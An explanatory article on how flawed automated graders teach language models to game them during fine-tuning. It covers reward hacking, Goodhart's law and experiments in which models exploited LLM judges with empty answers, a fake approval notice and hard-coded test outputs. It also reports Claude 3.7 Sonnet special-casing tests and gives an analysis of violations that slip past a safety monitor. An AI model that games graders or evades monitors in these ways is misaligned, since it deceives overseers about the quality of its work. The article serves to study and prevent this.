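# Whether gaming automated quality graders gives models unwanted traits during fine-tuning

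## How automated grading decides what a model learns

Companies that build large language models rely on automated graders, programs that score or accept a model's outputs during training, because there are too many outputs to grade by hand. When a grader accepts a bad output, training can teach the model to produce more like it. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made a program pass its tests by returning the expected test values instead of working out a general solution. Anthropic traced this habit to training, where such solutions could count as successes because they passed the tests.

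### Two routes from a grade to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or tasks, to shape how it answers questions, writes code or uses tools. A grader's verdict influences this further training in one of two ways.

Filtering is the simpler method. The developer has a model produce several outputs for each prompt, runs the grader over them, discards those it rejects and trains a model to imitate the rest. This last step is supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure a developer would use with human-written examples. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys dozens of such methods. In many of them, the developer repeats the cycle, using the newly trained model to write the next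 round of candidates. Any errors the grader accepts enter the training set unmarked, alongside the correct answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL) there is no fixed set of examples to imitate. The model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that highly scored outputs become more likely. One common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It draws a group of outputs to the same prompt and, in the plain account of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), compares each one with its peers:

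advantage = (score of this output − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times, with two attempts passing the tests and scoring 1 and six failing and scoring 0. Each pass has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If one of the two passing programs just returns the values the tests expect, it gets the same +1.7 as the sound one. If that program is the only one of the eight to pass, its advantage rises to about +2.6, because the formula gives more weight to rare successes. Exploits therefore get the largest advantage on tasks the model rarely solves properly. Anthropic likewise saw the special-casing mostly after Claude had tried and failed several times to find a general solution.

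Developers use both routes, sometimes with the same grader. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) built a judge that operates a generated web page in a live browser before scoring it. The team used the judge's scores as a reward in RL and also to select the best of four outputs for supervised fine-tuning. Filtering alone raised the score of an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus from 78 to 84 on a human-scored web-development benchmark. Graders are widely used because they often work, and the problems discussed here come from their errors.

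### Four kinds of grader and a typical error of each

A false positive is a bad output that the grader accepts as good, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. How much bad material goes into training depends on both this rate and how often the model fails. Suppose a grader accepts every good output and 5 percent of the bad ones. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 tasks right, the grader accepts those 100 and 45 of the 900 failures, so nearly a third of the accepted outputs are wrong. If the model gets 900 right, the grader accepts only 5 failures, and about half a percent of the accepted outputs are wrong.

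Verifiers check an answer against a reference or run tests on code. They apply those checks strictly but check nothing else. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), researchers gave models puzzles that call for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RL on verifiers often listed each train's direction instead of stating a rule. The verifier accepted the list because it only compared the directions with the correct ones. Test suites with too few tests cause a less obvious error. MBPP, a widely used collection of programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass all of them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, stresses that such a program passes every time the model writes it. Training therefore keeps rewarding the same mistake, whereas random grading noise tends to average out.

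A reward model is a network that gives an output a numerical score. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers, using people's preferences to teach it to score the preferred answer higher. Any trait that tends to accompany preferred answers can raise the score, even if it doesn't make an answer better. Because the score isn't a simple yes or no, a false positive here is a bad output that scores high enough for training to keep or reinforce it. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), current reward models overrate length, agreement with the user and expressed confidence, and longer answers are over-represented among the answers annotators chose.

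Such a bias can favor either longer or shorter answers. For *One Bias After Another* (2026), researchers padded correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to about 477 without making them wrong. An older reward model favored the padded versions, while some of the newest ones scored them lower. A reward model that penalizes length can prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one, so correcting for verbosity may just replace one kind of false positive with another.

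LLM judges are language models that grade another model's output, often by comparing it with a reference answer. They can grade free-form answers that a fixed rule can't. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered their typical error when an RL run collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many were only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept marking them correct. On a set of questions from many subjects, that judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted "Thought process:" as a complete answer 67 percent of the time. GPT-4o did so 29 percent of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet less than 1 percent. All three models are now old, but the wide variation in their error rates is a good reason not to quote a single rate for LLM judges in general.

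Quality classifiers label text good or bad to decide what enters a training set. They are small and fast, so developers use them mainly on web pages for the first stage of training, where a larger grader would cost too much. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) analyzed a common design, in which the classifier learns to tell a small trusted collection from ordinary web text. A document scores well if it looks like the trusted collection and unlike the rest of the web. They concluded that "quality" in this sense is close to similarity in style or subject.

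In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested the effect of style by instructing a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information unchanged. The rewriting moved about 5 to 7 percent of documents from rejection to acceptance, depending on the classifier. These figures are approximate because automatic rewriting introduces inaccuracies. Part of the fault lay in the labels used to train such classifiers, which come from a language model. On 100 documents chosen for their large shifts in score, human annotators gave ratings 0.77 points lower than that model did, on a scale of 0 to 5.

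### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Each of these graders produces a proxy, a score that stands in for the quality developers want. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in training. At first the score and the real quality rise together. Stronger optimization then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the grader's own training data, where superficial features come to dominate the score. Formal results on proxies specify when this must happen and when it need not.

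Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The standard example predates today's language models. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an RL agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress, and the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

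Researchers define reward hacking differently, which matters when comparing their counts. The Qwen Team treats it as a special case of the false positive, in which an agent exploits a leak, for instance by fetching the published fix for a bug from the internet. The team classes errors that get through because the tests are incomplete as ordinary false positives. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call every accepted error a hack.

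There is a case for the wider usage, because gaming a grader requires no intent. The boat agent had no concept of a race. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so if a grader overrates some feature, outputs with more of it win more often, and the next version of the model produces more of it. The Qwen Team observed this with judges that saw only a web page's source code and screenshots. These judges tended to score longer code higher, and the models in training wrote increasingly verbose code. Moya and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective. RL against a verifier maximizes the probability that an answer is accepted, and an accepted error raises that probability as much as a correct answer does. Total acceptance can therefore rise while errors make up a growing share of the accepted answers.

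Rewarding an error evidently does not guarantee that it spreads, at least in small models over a short training run. Zhang trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters against MBPP's limited tests and found that the wrong programs that earned a reward were mostly plain mistakes. The largest group showed no sign of deliberate cheating. The models had already produced the same wrong outputs before training, and the share of these outputs did not grow over 400 training steps. Zhang also cites an experiment by Zhou (2026) with an LLM judge, in which picking the best-scored of several outputs reproduced the score inflation seen in training, without any change to the model.

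### Poor answers, learned exploits and traits

These results make it necessary to distinguish two things that are often both called "reward hacking". One is a single poor answer that gets past a grader, which the model might have given anyway. The other is a learned exploit, a way of getting accepted that training has made more common on tasks where it is rewarded. To show that a model has learned an exploit, researchers have to compare it with an earlier version or with an otherwise identical model trained against a better grader, because a high score on bad outputs does not show that training caused them.

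A trait is a tendency that appears outside the tasks on which training rewarded it. A model that returns hard-coded values whenever it encounters a test suite has an exploit. It would also have a trait if the same training led it to claim, when summarizing a contract, that it had checked clauses it never opened. Traits can be trivial, like the overuse of creature words that OpenAI traced in its models to a reward signal, or they can involve honesty and safety. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a borderline case. Its special-casing appeared in real coding tools as well as in training, but on the same sort of task that training had rewarded, so it looks more like an exploit that persisted after training than a trait.

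### The five questions

Several things have to happen before a grader's error becomes a trait of a model in public use, and evidence that one of them has happened is weak evidence that the next has.

1. **Does the grader accept bad outputs?** Researchers can find out without training anything, by giving the grader outputs that they know to be bad, as Zhao and colleagues did with their empty openers.

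2. **Does training amplify them?** This takes a comparison across training. Zhang's small models collected plenty of reward for wrong code and showed no growth in it.

3. **Does the result spread beyond the task?** Only tests on material unlike the training tasks can settle this, and a model that cheats on every coding problem may behave normally everywhere else.

4. **Does it survive to release?** Developers test and correct their models before launch, with mixed success. Anthropic's user testing missed the special-casing, which was rare in ordinary use. Automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts, and the company's countermeasures made it less frequent without removing it.

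5. **How often does all this happen?** Case reports cannot supply the answer, because they come from developers who found a problem and chose to publish it. An estimate would need a count over many training runs, including the uneventful ones. Even for its own well-described case, Anthropic reported only that the behavior was infrequent in normal use, without giving a rate.

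## What theory predicts when a model is trained against an imperfect grader

Theory bears mainly on whether training amplifies the errors that a grader accepts. The simplest part of it is the arithmetic of selection.

### Why hard tasks fill a training set with errors

Suppose a grader accepts 95 percent of good outputs and 5 percent of bad ones. If g is the share of a model's outputs that are good before grading, then the share of accepted outputs that are good is

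0.95g ÷ (0.95g + 0.05(1 − g))

On a task where 10 percent of outputs are good, about 68 percent of the outputs this grader accepts are good. On a harder task where 1 percent are good, every 1,000 outputs include 10 good ones and 990 bad ones. The grader accepts on average 9.5 of the good ones and 49.5 of the bad ones, so only about 16 percent of the accepted outputs are good. The grader is equally accurate on both tasks, but the harder task has far more bad outputs for each good one. When fewer than 5 percent of outputs are good, most of the outputs this grader accepts are bad.

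An average over many tasks can hide this. If a model produces 1,000 outputs on easy tasks, where it is right 90 percent of the time, and 1,000 on hard tasks, where it is right 1 percent of the time, about 94 percent of the accepted outputs are correct. But nine in ten of the accepted errors come from the hard tasks, and among the accepted outputs on those tasks, errors outnumber correct outputs five to one. If a developer then drops the easy tasks because the model has little left to learn from them, most of the remaining training set is wrong.

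Even so, 16 percent good is better than 1 percent, and repeating the process can help further. If the developer trains a new model to reproduce the accepted mix and filters its outputs the same way, the good share rises to about 79 percent in the second round and 99 percent in the third. This assumes that the grader's mistakes fall at random among the bad outputs. Suppose instead that one kind of bad output, making up 5 percent of the bad ones, always passes and the rest never do. The false-positive rate is still 5 percent and the first round still gives 16 percent good, but the good share falls to 15 percent in the second round because the grader accepts the surviving bad outputs slightly more often than good ones.

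The general rule is that each kind of output grows or shrinks according to how its acceptance rate compares with the average:

new share = old share × (acceptance rate of that kind ÷ average acceptance rate)

We can therefore predict little about the effects of training from a single false-positive rate. It matters much more whether the grader reliably passes some recognizable kind of error, as Zhang found with wrong programs that pass MBPP's few tests every time. The rule also assumes that the new model copies the accepted mix exactly. Real training moves in smaller steps, so the rule predicts the direction of change better than the speed.

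### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The arithmetic above assumes that the grader's acceptance rates are fixed, but they can change as training changes the outputs. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that selecting for a proxy can make it diverge from the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals true quality plus random error, the top-scoring outputs are partly good and partly lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution:

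expected quality above average = score above average × (variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise))

If an LLM judge's scores vary as much from noise as from quality, answers that score 2 points above the mean are on average only 1 point better than the mean. Higher-scoring answers still tend to be better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this kind of error seems to be the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since a developer who knows how noisy the scores are can adjust for it.

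*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. A reward model trained on answers of up to 300 words, among which longer answers were usually better, may keep raising its score as answers grow to 3,000 words. This form is harder to anticipate because the proxy works well until outputs leave that range.

*Causal* Goodhart arises when a grader rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Well-researched answers tend to cite more sources, so a reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers with more citations. Adding citations to a careless answer then raises its score without improving the research behind it.

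*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own that acts on the measure. An example would be a coding model that worked out how its grader operates and rewrote the test file so that every program passed. Gao and colleagues did not expect this form in their experiments because their models were too weak to use such a strategy.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a well-chosen proxy can avoid these problems. It compares policies, which are rules that give each available action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are words. The paper calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy score can never make the true result worse.

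Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it.

If the robot can act at random, even the second proxy is hackable. A robot that cleans the attic one time in ten and does nothing else scores 0.1 on the proxy, while a robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0, even though the owner would much rather have the clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, any proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

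A policy can be represented by how often it takes each action in each situation. Its average reward is then a weighted sum of those frequencies, so each reward function slopes evenly across the space of policies, like a tilted plane. Unless the planes for the proxy and the true reward tilt in the same direction, there is always some change to the policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. This holds even among policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, because a small region of the space still leaves room for such a change.

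The result is less alarming than it sounds, because it rules out a guarantee against hacking without establishing how likely hacking is. It covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. If only finitely many policies are possible, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The definition of hackability is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of misranked policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. The definition also includes cases where the proxy undervalues something very good, though only cases where it overvalues something bad are much of a danger.

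A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), is closer to what developers worry about. It starts from a base policy, which for a language model could be the model before RL, and considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict. It allows a proxy to misrank many policies and still be useful, provided that training against it is better than not training.

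### How quality rises and then falls

Whether training helps can depend on how far it goes. Gao and colleagues measured this with models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They used its preferences to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized language models against the proxies while tracking the gold reward.

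They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. In RL, the proxy's score changes the model itself. The gold reward followed a different curve in each case:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

RL: R = d(a − b × log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the old one. The KL divergence is the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, averaged over outputs drawn from the new distribution. For best-of-n it depends only on n, and picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4. The constants a and b come from fitting the curves to the data, separately for each method. A larger a means quality climbs faster, and a larger b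 means over-optimization makes it fall sooner.

On the best-of-n curve, quality peaks at d = a ÷ 2b and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. On the RL curve, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond those points, the curves predict that the optimized model is worse than the original. The proxy score keeps rising well past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the decline in quality.

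Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to the forms of Goodhart's law. Noise alone would make the gold reward grow more slowly than the proxy score, which affects a, but it could not make the gold reward fall. They therefore attribute the fall, and most of b, to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxy models had a smaller b. Retraining the proxy on fresh judgments during RL should also help, though not with the losses from noise. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the training into k rounds with a new proxy for each adds b × d × log k to the final gold reward.

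Two of their other findings are less intuitive. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but over-optimized by about the same amount. A KL penalty, which subtracts reward as the model moves away from its starting point, worked much like stopping the training early. It did not produce better answers at a given distance from that point, though they suspected this result depended on their training settings.

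These fits come from models that are small by current standards, cover only two sizes of language model, and use a gold reward that was itself a model's score. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might fail once models became able to manipulate their graders. The rise and fall has held up better than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the RL curve to methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The curve fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues gave to best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the logarithm in the RL formula may not have any special significance.

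The role of data has also become clearer. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not fit a clean law to the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With M comparisons to train the proxy and a limit K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

A proxy trained on limited data thus supports only a limited amount of optimization, and K should grow in step with log M. Additional data brings diminishing returns, since the square root of log M grows by only about 40 percent when M rises from 600 to 300,000, the smallest and largest datasets in the experiments. With Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the predicted relationship with M explained about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gain. The experiments selected or reweighted answers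 from a fixed model and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, so the law still needs to be tested in full RL training and with human judges.

### Why rare, very large errors are worse

Under strong optimization, the size of a grader's largest errors matters more than their average size. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so huge values are rare but not negligible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty completely ineffective.

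They write the score as true quality plus an error. Imagine an output whose error adds 1,000 points to its score, and a trained model that produces it 1 percent of the time. The average score rises by about 10 points, with no improvement in quality. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

share of such outputs × log(that share ÷ their original probability)

If the starting model produces outputs with such extreme errors once in a million times, the KL divergence is only about 0.09. With a light-tailed error, those outputs would be vastly rarer. If their original probability were e^−1000, the KL divergence would be about 10, more than a hundred times as much. An error ten times as large needs to appear only a tenth as often to raise the average score by the same amount, so with a heavy tail the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger. Kwa and colleagues proved that,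 when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high score, almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no more real quality than it had.

The same thing can happen in filtering. Suppose a developer keeps only outputs that score above some threshold, and the grader's errors are independent of quality. If the errors are light-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than usual) and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold keeps raising the average quality of the outputs kept. If the errors have a much heavier tail than quality does, a sufficiently high threshold selects outputs almost entirely for their errors, and average quality falls back to that of unfiltered outputs. A stricter threshold can therefore produce a worse training set. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that the outcome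 depends on the tail. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal.

The measurements are somewhat reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences of words with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best of these 1 percent of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Their search could not cover every possible output, and both reward models are old and small.

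Even when errors are light-tailed, the favorable result requires them to be independent of quality. They often aren't, for instance when the features that inflate a score also make the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. Limiting the range of scores rules out extreme values, but a verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can still give a wrong answer a 1.

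### When breaking a rule pays

Developers can also penalize the behavior they don't want. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes a model that earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when a monitor catches it violating a safety rule. The monitor is another imperfect grader, and here its important error is to miss a violation. Breaking the rule pays when

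extra reward from the violation > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a violation brings an extra reward of 1, the monitor detects 30 percent of violations, and the penalty is 2. The expected penalty is 0.6, so a violation gains 0.4 on average. To make the average gain negative, the developer would have to detect more than half of violations or raise the penalty above about 3.3. The model can learn to break the rule without calculating any of this, as long as it occasionally does so during training and RL reinforces the attempts that escape detection.

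Both sides of the inequality can change. If training also makes violations harder to spot and detection drops to 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed 10. Baum therefore argues that more training can reduce safety, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive. The extra reward depends on the task. A violation gains a model little on a task it can do honestly, so a modest penalty is enough, but on a task it would otherwise fail, the violation earns the entire reward for success. The incentive to cheat is therefore strongest on hard tasks, which also supply most of the errors the grader accepts.

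*hacktrace* (2026) describes an experiment with coding models in which the penalty for cheating was too small. A program that passed by cheating received a reward of about 0.56 or 0.66 after the penalty, depending on which of two detection methods was used, while a failed attempt received about −0.08. So on problems whose visible tests no honest solution could pass, cheating still earned the highest reward. In separate runs with a penalty weight of 10, the cheating rate was only 0.3 percent under one method and 1.2 percent under the other.

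The same experiment also shows that the inequality is a poor guide to how often models cheat. At the smaller weight, the models trained under the heavier penalty cheated more, and the researchers could not explain why. An incentive indicates which behavior training favors, but how often that behavior appears also depends on whether the model happens to try it, how quickly it learns and what else the training rewards.

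Baum's two further conclusions rest on arguments about incentives, not measurements. Training can favor motivated reasoning, which is bent towards a convenient conclusion, even when no grader scores the reasoning. Separate training in good behavior may also fail to carry over, because a model that can tell it apart from training against the imperfect grader can learn to follow safety rules in the former and get around them in the latter.

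### Where the theory stops

These results predict that training will amplify an error if the grader accepts it more readily than the alternatives, and they identify conditions that make this worse, such as hard tasks, long optimization and heavy-tailed errors. They cover only behavior that a grader scores, so they do not predict what the model will do on ungraded tasks.

Whether rewarded cheating spreads to other behavior depends on how a network generalizes from its training. Two models could use the same hard-coding exploit while only one is also dishonest outside coding. If training contains only coding tasks, both earn the same reward, so neither the selection arithmetic nor the incentive condition favors one over the other. Baum comes closest to addressing this question, but argues only that a model can learn to behave differently in different settings, which is compatible with both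 a narrow exploit and a broad trait.

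## Experiments in which models learned to get wrong answers accepted

To test whether training amplifies the errors that a grader rewards, researchers train a model against an imperfect grader and compare the grades with the correct answers. In some experiments the model learned to exploit the grader, but in others it hardly did, even though the grader could be exploited.

### Empty answers that judges accept

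Empty answers are the easiest exploits to recognize. After the training run that collapsed into openers such as "Solution", Zhao and colleagues tried ten empty answers on a range of LLM judges, which often accepted even a single punctuation mark. Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Averaged over five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the empty answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Acceptance rates also varied by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted almost none of the empty answers on questions from many subjects, but it accepted a blank space 58 percent of the time on a set of high-school mathematics problems.

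*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that "Thought process:" came to make up 94 percent of the outputs in the collapsed run. It also describes an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which 5 of 10 repeat runs against an LLM judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Nobody had taught these models to produce such outputs beforehand.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts whether a model will learn to fool it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a rule-based verifier and an LLM judge that reviewed every answer the rules rejected. With an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the model's average benchmark score reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the rules alone. They then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. It now recognized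 62 percent of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49 percent, and a larger share of the answers it approved were correct. But the model in training found patterns that fooled the improved judge, and its best score was only 55.6. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training with more accurate judgments does not necessarily produce better models on open-ended medical and scientific questions.

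### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

A judge may have a dozen flaws of this kind, and a model in training usually learns to exploit one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tried to predict which one. They tested 14 patterns of empty answer, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues, on seven judges with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. The patterns included a lone "{", random characters, the word "True", a fake system notice telling the judge to approve, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The six judges whose accuracy they measured graded ordinary answers correctly 93 to 99 percent of the time, but one of the six accepted the bare claim on 90 percent of problems.

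A judge can reward a pattern only if the model produces it. Lyu and colleagues therefore measured two rates before training and combined them into a score they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

This is the number of rewarded responses the pattern can expect in each step at the start of training.

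Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which almost never gave empty answers by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns. They therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with empty ones. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the model so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage, which kept a pattern's frequency independent of how well it fooled the judges.

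Each of the 36 main runs trained a model with GRPO for 300 steps. Of these, 24 used four judges, with 12 runs on hard problems and 12 on easy ones. Another 9 runs, all on hard problems, used three more judges that had been held back to test whether the result would carry over. The other 3 were controls with nothing planted. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of answers that were wrong in that way and accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

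Models exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern they exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, which is a pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the model produced it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs, and it was the one the model produced most often in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

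Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a model will exploit a given pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97 percent of the time, and the false-positive rate alone did so 94 percent of the time. A developer can therefore make a mostly accurate list of dangerous flaws by testing only the judge, but must also sample the model to predict which flaw it will exploit first.

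Six further runs tested the score more directly, each with only two planted patterns. One run used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. At each step, the model wrote 8 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 256 responses. Before training, 2.46 percent of its responses were a lone "{", which the judge accepted 69 percent of the time, and 0.66 percent were "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86 percent of the time.

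- "{": 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69 ≈ 4.3 rewarded responses per step
- "Thought process:": 256 × 0.0066 × 0.86 ≈ 1.5 rewarded responses per step

The false-positive rate predicts that the model will exploit "Thought process:" first, while exposure predicts "{". The model exploited "{" first, at step 40. Lyu and colleagues had predicted step 62, with a range of 33 to 117. Exposure also predicted the right pattern in the other five runs, and each time exploitation began within the predicted range but earlier than the predicted step.

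In the same run, "Thought process:" began spreading quickly at step 50 and had replaced "{" by step 300. The selection rule explains why. At the start, the judge accepted about a fifth of all responses. It accepted both patterns more often than that, so both spread, and "{" grew faster because it was more common. Once "{" filled most of the outputs, the average acceptance rate approached the rate for "{", and only a pattern the judge accepted even more often could still gain. Exposure therefore predicts which pattern the model exploits first, while the false-positive rate has more influence on which one it ends up using, provided the model still sometimes produces the better-accepted pattern.

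Newer judges can still have such flaws. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 85 percent of problems and almost none of the other patterns. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same year, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 percent of problems, "True" on 0.4 percent, and nothing else.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, which the original model had solved five to seven times in eight, even though some patterns on those problems had an exposure as high as 9.4.

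The judges were not more lenient on hard problems. They accepted about 15 percent of the empty answers in both sets. The difference comes from the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of 8, each accepted response has the advantage

√(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

An accepted response's advantage is about 2.5 when the judge accepts only one of the eight responses and about 0.5 when it accepts six. (The earlier figure of +2.6 used a slightly different standard deviation.) Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of responses to hard problems and about 65 percent of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard problems.

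How much a model gains from gaming a judge also depends on how often its other responses are rejected. One judge accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems. That is far above the average acceptance rate on hard problems, so the model gains by producing "{". On easy problems, most honest attempts succeed, so "{" does no better than average and the model gains nothing by switching. This fits the theoretical point that cheating is rewarded most where honest success is rare. However, the two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

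The main limitation of these experiments is that Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns. In the main runs, empty answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would overlook. In the six later runs, they made up 3 to 3.8 percent. The three controls with nothing planted showed no exploitation. This was expected, because 19 matches in 174,760 responses give an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepts every one, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in the main runs. Halving the exposure in those runs roughly doubled the number of steps before a pattern spread. If that relation held for much rarer patterns, one with an exposure of 0.03 would take about 10,000 steps to spread. The controls therefore give little information about long training runs. The model was also very small, all the problems had whole-number answers, and the detectors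 could find only the 14 known patterns.

### Wrong answers that look right

A developer who reads a few outputs will notice a model that answers "{", but is less likely to notice an arithmetic mistake in a well-presented solution. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied self-play, in which a single model writes and grades the answers. Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each grade-school mathematics problem and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou also checked the final answers against the correct ones, but did not use the results in training.

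After two rounds of training, the judge approved 94 percent of answers, up from 72 percent, but the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent. Nearly all of the increase came from wrong answers, of which the judge accepted 65 percent before training and 91 percent afterwards. The newly accepted errors were neatly laid out, unpadded and on average shorter than before, but their arithmetic was wrong.

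A control run shows that rewarding the judge's approval caused this. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead and kept everything else the same, approval barely changed and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

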